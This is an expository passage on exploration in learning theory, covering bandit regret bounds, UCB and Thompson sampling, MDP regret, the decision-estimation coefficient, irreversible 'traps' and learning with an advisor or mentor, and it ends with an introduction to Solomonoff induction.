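Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and another with probability $0.5+\Delta$. After $n$ plays of an arm, its average reward typically differs from the true probability by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The agent can tell the arms apart only once this error is well below $\Delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ plays. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes hundreds of plays, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes tens of thousands.

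Better analysis of the results cannot avoid this. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the average evidence one observation gives for the true distribution against a rival. For these two arms it is about $2\Delta^2$ per play, so after far fewer than $1/\Delta^2$ plays their records look almost the same.

The lower bound on regret for $K$ arms comes from comparing two problems. In the first, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, at least half the arms get no more than $2T/K$ plays on average. The second problem raises the probability for one of these arms to $0.5+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{K/T}$. The agent would need about $1/\Delta^2$ plays of that arm to detect the change, which is several times $2T/K$. It therefore behaves almost as before, so it chooses other arms in most rounds and loses an average of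 $\Delta$ each time. Its regret is of order $\Delta T$, or $\sqrt{KT}$.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives an explicit version. For small $\Delta$, every algorithm's regret on the worst problem of this kind is at least about

$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac{1}{K}-\Delta\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right).$$

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this reaches its maximum of 64 at a gap of 0.014. An agent that chose arms at random would have a regret of 128 on the same problem.

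### Why regret can also be logarithmic

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically. As *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) notes, their bound covers consistent policies, which are those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ in every problem of the class. If arm $a$ pays 1 with probability $\mu_a$ and otherwise nothing, the best arm has probability $\mu^*$, and $\Delta_a = \mu^*-\mu_a$, then

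$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

For the slot machines that pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.34, and the regret grows at least like $1.18\ln T$. This lower bound is about 11 after 10,000 rounds and 16 after a million. The growth is logarithmic because the agent has to keep checking machine B. If it dropped B for good while the chance of error was still one in a thousand, that chance would add a fixed amount to its expected regret in every later round. Reducing the chance to about $1/T$ takes about $\ln T/0.34$ plays of B.

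This bound does not apply to two agents from the earlier examples. The agent that commits after ten trials of each machine is not consistent, since its 3 per cent chance of error makes its regret proportional to $T$. The Bayesian agent whose regret stays below 1.25 knows both payout rates, so it does not have to keep checking B. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) proves that the best an agent with such knowledge can achieve is bounded regret of order $1/\Delta$. If the agent knows only the gap, its regret again grows logarithmically with $T$.

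The logarithmic bound and the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound are compatible because the first describes a fixed problem as $T$ grows, while the second covers the hardest problem for each $T$. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.001 between the arms' mean rewards leads to a regret of at most 10, even if the agent always plays the worse arm. A good algorithm also has little regret when the gap is 0.4, because it can detect the gap within a few dozen plays. The worst gap is near 0.01, which takes about as many plays to detect as there are rounds. As $T$ grows, the worst gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so no single problem stays the hardest. PAC rates and universal rates differ for the same reason.

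*KL-UCB-switch* (2018) shows that one algorithm can be optimal by both standards when the rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) proves that if the range is unknown, an algorithm can have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ only if the regret it guarantees on individual problems is also at least of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

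Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms rank arms by how good they could plausibly be. In a standard version, the agent first plays each arm once. Before each later round, it computes for every arm

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has played it, and $t$ the number of rounds so far. It then plays the arm with the highest total. Suppose that after 100 rounds it has won 63 of 90 plays on A and 3 of 10 on B. A's total is 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02, and B's is 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the agent plays B. If B's average stays near 0.3, the agent returns to A after about eight more plays.

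The regret bound follows from the size of the bonus. With high probability, every arm's true mean lies within one bonus of its average. The best arm's total is then at least its true mean, and a worse arm's total is at most its own mean plus twice its bonus. The agent can choose the worse arm only while twice the bonus is at least $\Delta$, which allows at most $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about $8\ln T/\Delta$ in total. This bound grows logarithmically in $T$, as the Lai-Robbins formula does, but its constant is much larger. For a gap of 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 184, while the Lai-Robbins formula gives 11.

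Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with random draws. When each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, the agent can start with a uniform prior over each arm's win probability. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, its beliefs about that arm follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+w$ and $1+l$. In each round, the agent draws one win probability per arm from these distributions, plays the arm with the highest draw and updates its beliefs about that arm. It therefore plays each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the evidence so far. With the record above, it would play B next with a probability of about 0.7 per cent, whereas UCB would certainly play it.

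Thompson sampling can miss easily obtained information, because it only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. Suppose that one of $K$ arms gives a reward of 1 with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and the others do so with probability 0.5. An extra arm gives no reward but displays the number of the best arm. Playing the extra arm once would identify the best arm and add at most 1 to the regret. Thompson sampling never plays it, because it is not the best arm under any hypothesis. An optimistic agent that acts on the most favorable hypothesis it has not ruled out never plays it either. Both search through the $K$ arms instead.

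### Environments with states

In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also move the agent between states, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the step number. An MDP is tabular if the agent learns about each state-action pair separately. Suppose a tabular MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent plays $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, restarting after each one. Then the minimax regret, which is the worst-case regret of the best algorithm, is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$.

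A bandit gives a rough picture of this formula. There are $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action to try, and one good choice can affect an episode's total reward by up to $H$. A bandit with $HSA$ arms and rewards up to $H$ has regret of order $H\sqrt{HSAN}$, which is the same quantity. Other conventions give formulas that look different but are equivalent:

| Range of rewards | Unit of time | Minimax regret |
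|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 per step | $N$ episodes | $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$ |
| 0 to 1 per step | $T = HN$ steps | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| 0 to 1 per episode | $N$ episodes | $\sqrt{HSAN}$ |

Optimism works here too. Before each episode, the algorithm UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from its counts. It then works backwards from the last step and, for every state and action, adds the immediate reward, the expected value of the next state and a bonus for rarely tried actions. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest total. Because values pass backwards, a bonus at a distant state also raises the totals of the actions that lead there.

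Until October 2026, every proved upper bound exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Most earlier algorithms made the bonus so large that, with high probability, no estimate ever fell below the true value, and this put a factor of $\log N$ into the bonus. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, let the factor shrink as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall short, but they prove that the total loss from this is also of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$. Their regret bound is of order

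$$\sqrt{H^3SAN} + H^3S^2A(\log N)^2.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and all constants set to 1, the second term is larger than the first until about 30 trillion episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already covered smaller numbers of episodes. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the minimax regret for every $N$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$ and $HN$, up to logarithmic factors.

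According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the same example, where the maximum total reward per episode is 20, getting within 1 of the best total reward takes about 320,000 episodes. The agent therefore does not have to try each of the about $10^{120}$ deterministic policies.

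### The combination lock

An agent sometimes still has to try policies one by one. A combination lock has one correct sequence of $H$ actions out of $A^H$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the correct sequence and 0 otherwise. If it sees only the reward, each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. With six digits from 0 to 9, there are a million sequences, and the agent needs about half a million attempts on average.

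A class of a million hypotheses is small by the standards of PAC learning, where a few hundred labeled examples suffice for an error of 5 per cent. But a predictor can meet that standard without identifying the sequence that opens the lock. If it predicts "stays shut" for every sequence, it is wrong about only one in a million, and that one is the sequence an agent has to find.

The agent no longer needs exponentially many episodes if it sees the state after each action and the state shows whether the digits so far are correct. It can then find the digits one after another, with at most nine errors for each, or 54 failed episodes in all. Foster and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent in a tabular problem cannot avoid needing a number of episodes exponential in $H$ if it observes only rewards, but needs only polynomially many if it observes the states. The agent must also use what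 it sees, because if it enters random digits in every episode, its chance of opening the lock is still one in a million each time.

When there are too many states to visit, theorists assume that knowledge about some states carries over to others. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for this case with regret of order $Hd\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the algorithm has to solve a complex optimization problem in each episode. Broader conditions, such as low Bellman rank and bilinear classes, limit the number of independent ways a candidate value function can be wrong, so tests under a limited number of policies can rule out the bad candidates.

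An agent can know that the optimal value of each action is linear in the features and still need exponentially many episodes to find the linear formula. Foster and colleagues recover a lower bound of order $2^d$ for environments in which only the optimal values are linear. If such an environment is also deterministic, the bound falls to order $d$.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure the cost of exploration in bandits and reinforcement learning alike. In each round, the agent chooses a decision $\pi$, which may be an arm or a policy for a whole episode, and observes an outcome drawn from $M(\pi)$, where $M$ is the true environment. Let $f^M(\pi)$ be the expected reward and $\pi_M$ the best decision in $M$. For a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, a reference environment $\bar M$ and a number $\gamma>0$, the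 coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\bar M)=\inf_{p}\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The reference $\bar M$ is the agent's current guess about the environment. The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over decisions, and an adversary then chooses the environment $M$ that makes the bracket largest. The difference $f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)$ is the regret of one round if $M is the true environment. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ measures how easily the outcome of $\pi$ distinguishes $M$ from $\bar M$. It is 0 when the two outcome distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much regret the agent will accept for a unit of information. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose $p$ so that, whichever environment is the true one,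 it either has little regret or learns a lot.

For a $K$-armed bandit, let $\bar M$ pay with probability 0.5 on every arm, and let $M_i$ differ from it only in paying with probability $0.5+\Delta$ on arm $i$. Only arm $i$ distinguishes the two, and there the squared distance is about $\Delta^2$. If the adversary picks $i$ at random, every distribution $p$ gives the bracket the same average value,

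$$\Delta\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)-\frac{\gamma\Delta^2}{K}.$$

This is largest at $\Delta=(K-1)/(2\gamma)$, where it equals $(K-1)^2/(4\gamma K)$, or roughly $K/(4\gamma)$ when $K$ is large. The coefficient is therefore at least of order $K/\gamma$, and Foster and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order.

If the agent also has the arm that displays the number of the best arm, and that arm displays 0 under $\bar M$, then the arm's squared distance is 2 for every $M_i$. If the agent plays it with probability $1/4\gamma$, the expected information offsets any gap up to one half, and the coefficient for this set of environments is at most $1/8\gamma$, whatever the number of arms. The coefficient for the six-digit lock with reward-only feedback, by contrast, stays near or above one half until $\gamma$ reaches about 250,000.

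An algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions turns the definition into a regret bound. In each round, it estimates the environment from past data, uses the estimate as $\bar M$, computes the minimizing $p$ and draws its decision from $p$. By the definition, its expected regret in that round is at most the coefficient plus $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the true environment and the estimate. Summed over all rounds, this gives

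$$R_T \le T\cdot\sup_{\bar M}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\bar M)+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Est},$$

where Est is the total squared estimation error. For a finite class, a suitable estimator keeps its expected value below $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$. In the other direction, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\min\{T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\gamma\}$ for every $\gamma$ above roughly $\sqrt{T}$, if the coefficient covers only environments close enough to the reference and one ignores logarithmic factors. With a coefficient of order $K/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ recovers the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound.

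These bounds give a test of learnability somewhat like the one the VC dimension gives for prediction. Under mild conditions, if estimation error grows more slowly than $T^p$ for some $p < 1$, and the coefficient falls at least as fast as some positive power of $1/\gamma$, then there is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T^q$ for some $q < 1$. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every positive power of $1/\gamma$, no algorithm achieves such regret.

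### The missing estimation term

Only the upper bound contains Est, and neither bound is always tight. For $K$-armed bandits, the lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ is tight, and a refined upper bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. For linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional action, the upper bound of about $d\sqrt{T}$ is tight, and the lower bound of $\sqrt{dT}$ is too small. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) removed other differences between the bounds by putting a fixed limit on the information term, but did not remove the difference due to Est.

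*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the proof of the lower bound. The proof compares a reference environment with one alternative at a time, so the bound captures the difficulty of exploring but misses the difficulty of identifying one environment among many. The paper measures the missing difficulty with a fractional covering number, which is the smallest $n$ for which one fixed distribution over decisions picks a near-optimal decision with probability at least $1/n$ in every environment of the class. For the six-digit lock, this number is a million.

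Chen and colleagues use the fractional covering number to close the gap up to polynomial factors for convex classes, in which any random mixture of two hypotheses is also a hypothesis. They also show which bandit problems an agent can learn in finite time, but their upper and lower bounds on the time differ exponentially. A wide gap is to be expected when the bounds depend only on this number, because adding the arm that displays the answer can reduce the search to a single play without changing the number.

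*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) defines a decision-estimation coefficient for agents that need not model the environment in full. It is never larger than the one used in earlier work on such agents, and the improvement can be arbitrarily large. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) gives lower bounds on regret that depend on the permitted probability of failure. In the same year, Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient to hypotheses that describe the environment only partially.

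The coefficient's bounds assume that the true environment draws each round's outcome independently of earlier rounds. The agent can therefore try any decision once and lose at most one round's reward.

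## Irreversible mistakes

A bad decision does limited harm if the agent is free to choose again in the next round. When actions have lasting effects, trying a bad action once can deprive the agent of all later reward. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to the horizon, whatever the agent does afterwards.

### What counts as a trap

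For a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the definition can be exact. Let $V_\gamma(s)$ be the highest expected discounted reward from state $s$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. Let $Q_\gamma(s,a)$ be the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, these tend to limits $V^0(s)$ and $Q^0(s,a)$, which are long-run average rewards. Action $a$ risks a trap in state $s$ if

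$$Q^0(s,a) < V^0(s) = \max_{a'} Q^0(s,a').$$

A mistake that only causes a long delay does not meet this definition. Suppose a wrong action brings 1,000 rounds without reward, after which the agent can choose again. The agent loses half of all reward over 2,000 rounds but only 0.1 per cent over a million, so the fraction lost approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same distinction between irrevocable consequences and long but finite ones.

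Delays still affect how soon a guarantee becomes useful. For example, a class may contain delays of every finite length, with either of two actions as the wrong one. An agent that switches actions after a bad outcome has regret no greater than the delay, so the class is learnable. But for every horizon $T$, some members have delays longer than $T$, and within $T$ rounds such a delay is as bad as a permanent loss.

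A rare disaster is a trap if it is permanent and avoidable. Suppose machine X gives a reward of 1 a round, but each play has a one in 1,000 chance of ending all reward permanently, while machine Y gives 0.9 a round without that risk. Over 100 rounds, always playing X earns 95.2 on average and always playing Y earns 90. Over 10,000 rounds, X earns about 1,000 on average and Y earns 9,000. An agent that tests X 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the disaster. If the disaster stopped rewards for only ten rounds, X would average about 0.99 a round and be the better machine. If every action carried the same risk of permanent loss, none would be a trap, because an agent that knew the environment would lose just as much.

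### Two environments that no policy can learn

Hutter's left-right pair of environments shows that some classes with traps are unlearnable. In the first environment, going left on the first step brings reward 1 forever and going right brings reward 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. The agent has observed nothing before its first action, so it goes left with the same probability $p$ in both environments. Nothing it does later changes its reward. Its expected regret over $T$ rounds is therefore $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second.

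These two figures add up to $T$ for every policy, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Choosing by coin toss makes both exactly $T/2$. Over 10,000 rounds, the best randomized policy therefore has a worst-case expected regret of 5,000. With ten actions, only one of which leads to reward, this rises to 9,000, because every policy gives some action a probability of at most one-tenth, and that action may be the right one.

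Adding a cautious option reduces the loss but does not make the class learnable. Suppose a third action gives a reward of 0.8 per round forever. An agent that takes it has a regret of $0.2T$ in both environments. This is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, and it still grows in proportion to $T$.

Traps are a problem for a learning agent when different actions are fatal under different hypotheses and the agent can find out which action is fatal only by acting. More computing power does not help, because the agent lacks information that it needs before the irreversible step. If going left is fatal under every hypothesis, the agent goes right and loses nothing.

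### Assumptions that exclude traps

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning depend on an assumption that limits how much reward a mistake can lose. In episodic learning, the environment returns to its initial state after every $H$ steps, so one bad episode adds at most $H$ to the regret. This makes regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$ possible over $N$ episodes.

Kosoy points out that some episodic regret bounds use a weaker benchmark instead of assuming a reset. The state carries over between episodes, and the benchmark for each episode is the best policy from the state the agent has reached. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, and an agent enters a state of permanent zero reward in the first of 1,000 ten-step episodes. Its regret under this benchmark is at most 10, because no policy can earn anything in the later episodes. Its regret can be 10,000 when compared with the best policy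 from the start. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Another common assumption is that the environment has finitely many states and is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other with probability 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of such environments is learnable, even if the agent cannot observe the state directly.

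If the agent can observe the environment's state, how fast it learns depends on the diameter $d$, the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, Leike cites an upper bound on regret of order $dS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dSAT}$. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 20 and constants set to 1, the upper bound becomes informative after 160,000 steps. With a diameter of 1,000, this takes 400 million steps. The agent can still undo every mistake, but the bound may become informative too late to be useful.

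Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a condition that also applies to environments with infinitely many states. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest discounted reward attainable in $\mu$ after the history before step $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*_\mu$ be the policy that attains it. The environment is recoverable if

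$$\sup_\pi \left|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})]\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty.$$

In other words, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy can expect almost as much future reward as one that behaved optimally throughout.

In a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $T$. This result requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its regret also grows more slowly than $T$ under these conditions.

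The proof combines two facts. Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to the best attainable from its own position, and recoverability brings the value of that position close to that of the position an informed agent would have reached. From some step $t_0$ on, an informed agent's discounted future reward therefore exceeds the learner's by less than $\varepsilon$. Leike and colleagues then show that the undiscounted regret over $T$ steps is at most

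$$t_0 + \varepsilon(T-t_0+1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}H_T(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_T(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after $T$ beyond which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the bound is about 2,460, or 0.025 a step. But the theorem does not tell the agent how large $t_0$ is, so it gives no rate.

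With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a strong assumption. Suppose repairing a mistake always takes 100 steps without reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those steps account for 63 per cent of the remaining discount weight, however late the mistake occurs, so the environment is not recoverable even though it contains no trap. If the discount weights are instead $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the effective horizon grows without bound, and every communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable.

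Short-sighted discounting can also trap an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Suppose such an agent has discount factor $\gamma = 0.4$ and can take either a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or 0.5 on every step. The discounted values, scaled by $1-\gamma$, are 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent takes the immediate reward. Its undiscounted regret over $T$ steps is $0.5T-1$.

### The price of trying everything

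Without recoverability, an agent can be asymptotically optimal and still receive no reward, because it only has to do as well as possible from its current position. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger result. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, and the true environment satisfies an assumption they call No Heaven, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

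An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the optimal value with probability 1. The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, although the agent may still receive single rewards of 1 infinitely often.

An event is a set of infinite histories. It is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some computable policy, followed for $k$ steps from that situation, causes the event with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

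The title of the paper comes from applying the theorem to the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for any set of histories. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later observations no longer depend on the agent's actions. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. They reason that an agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself, so losing all of them would mean a great loss of capacity. Their example is mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

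The main step in the proof is to show that, for any computable policy, any recognizable situation that recurs forever and any number of steps $m$, the agent follows the policy for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose instead that it does so exactly $n$ times. Consider a second computable environment that is identical to the true one until the agent does so once more, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes this extra attempt, so it has the same experience in both environments and its value stays below 1. But in the second environment it repeatedly reaches points where one more action would make every later reward 1, and the optimal value at those points is 1. Its value therefore does not converge to the optimum there, which contradicts the assumption. A full proof needs induction on $m$, because the agent must also start the sequence of $m$ steps often enough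 to come within one action of completing it.

If destruction remains accessible, the agent therefore tries infinitely many times to follow a policy that destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts, at most 0.7 per cent after 5,000, and zero with infinitely many. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose value only has to converge on average over time, if the danger is accessible in a positive fraction of steps.

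The theorem sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, which may come later than any horizon of practical interest. "Incapacitated" also covers an agent that has reached a safe place and kept all its useful abilities. The proof requires the agent to be optimal even in environments where an apparently fatal action leads to permanent maximal reward. If its designers could rule out such environments, the agent would not have this reason to test the action.

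Giving up asymptotic optimality means leaving some possibilities untested. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. An agent that leaves such a possibility untested may forgo a large reward forever. Its designers therefore need another standard of success, and Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent should do at least as well as a mentor.

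### Learning from an advisor

An advisor can make the left-right pair learnable. If the agent delegates its first action to an advisor who goes left in one environment and right in the other, it earns the full reward in both. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because each hypothesis now describes an advisor as well as an environment, and the advisor's choice provides the missing information.

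Kosoy generalizes this idea in delegative reinforcement learning. On each round, the agent either acts for itself or lets the advisor choose, and it observes the advisor's action and the next state. Each of the $N$ hypotheses consists of a finite-state Markov decision process and a policy for the advisor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never risks a trap, and that in every state it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$.

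The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent checks each action that is optimal under the sampled hypothesis before taking it. If the advisor would sometimes take the action in this state under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

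Each delegation helps to settle the disagreement. If the advisor takes the doubtful action, the agent can reject any hypothesis under which the advisor never would. If the advisor repeatedly avoids it, the sampled hypothesis becomes less credible. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probability that the advisor would avoid the action 20 times in a row if that hypothesis were true is below 12.2 per cent.

Kosoy proves that total discounted regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and that, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ and all other factors set to 1, this means a regret of 1,000 out of a maximum reward of 10,000, with ten delegations. With $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$, the regret is one million out of 100 million, with 100 delegations. Ten times as many hypotheses make the bound on regret about 32 times as large, ignoring a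 logarithmic factor.

The agent can do much better than its advisor. With two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an advisor who chooses at random satisfies the assumption, since neither machine is a trap. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn 0.2 less per round, on average, than one that always played the better machine.

The requirement that the advisor never risk a trap is much stricter. An advisor who took a fatal action even once in 1,000 times would violate it. The agent treats as safe any action the advisor sometimes takes, so it might then take the fatal action itself whenever its sampled hypothesis recommended it.

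Cohen and colleagues use a mentor in the much larger class of all computable environments. Their agent, Mentee, starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both priors must give positive weight to the truth and have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so for various lengths of time. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

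If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring tends to zero and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, up to a vanishing error. Because the total information to be gained is finite, Mentee eventually has little left to learn from the mentor. It can then accurately predict the value of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it does not keep following a policy that is clearly worse. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one gives no rate of convergence.

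The guarantee also compares Mentee's policy with the mentor's from the position Mentee has reached. If Mentee enters a trap while acting for itself, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues accept that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalization could still destroy the agent when it is not exploring.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, Thompson sampling and two other agents designed for asymptotic optimality, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Thompson sampling and the other two agents explored until they fell into traps. The test shows how valuable a mentor with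 perfect knowledge of the traps can be, but it does not cover mentors who make mistakes.

### Acting without an advisor

If no competent advisor exists, the necessary knowledge must come from elsewhere. Designers can train an agent in a simulation, but Kosoy notes that it may leave out details that matter in the physical world. An agent can also restrict itself to actions it can probably reverse, if it already knows which ones those are. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to provide surroundings in which a mistake may break a child's arm but not their neck.

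A Bayesian can reply that the agent's prior already determines which risks are worth taking. In the left-right pair with the third action that pays 0.8 a round, suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the environment where left is the correct choice. Going left then has an expected reward of 0.9 a round, so the agent goes left. If the probability is only 0.75, it takes the third action. Each choice maximizes expected reward under the agent's beliefs, and the impossibility result shows that every policy does badly in at least one of the environments.

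The objection is that this gives no guarantee in the actual environment. With the prior of 0.9, the agent's Bayesian regret is $0.1T$, the lowest possible. For the environment in which left is fatal, dividing this by the prior weight of 0.1 gives a regret bound of $T$, which every agent satisfies. In that environment the agent in fact receives no reward. Choosing by the worst case would guarantee the reward of 0.8 without any prior, but only because the agent knows that the third action is safe. If every action is fatal under some hypothesis, all actions have the same worst case, so this rule cannot choose between them.

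A prior also determines when the agent stops looking for something better. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that can always get a reward of 0.5 from one action. A second action gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving 1. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Trying it again would then have an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never does. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent gets half the available reward forever.

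## Universal prediction and what it misses

Solomonoff induction is the theory of sequence prediction on which Hutter built universal artificial intelligence. It shows how well a learner that only predicts can do when its hypothesis class contains every computable source of data. An unknown source $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits. The predictor sees the bits one at a time and, before each one, gives a probability that it will be 1.

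### Programs as hypotheses

Each hypothesis is a program that computes the output probabilities of a possible source. Programs are self-delimiting strings of bits, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest such program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it.

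Solomonoff induction gives each source $\nu$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. A source with a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one in a million. To see why the weights cannot add up to more than 1, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses. The universal mixture is

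$$M(x_1\ldots x_n)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_1\ldots x_n),$$

and the predictor obtains the probability of the next bit by conditioning on the bits so far:

$$M(1\mid x_1\ldots x_n)=\frac{M(x_1\ldots x_n1)}{M(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

Suppose there were only three sources. The first always outputs 1 and has a 3-bit program. The second is a fair coin with a 4-bit program. The third alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1, and has a 5-bit program. After a first 1, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.75. After two 1s, this rises to 0.94. If the third bit is 0, only the coin still fits, and the probability that the next bit is 1 falls to 0.5.

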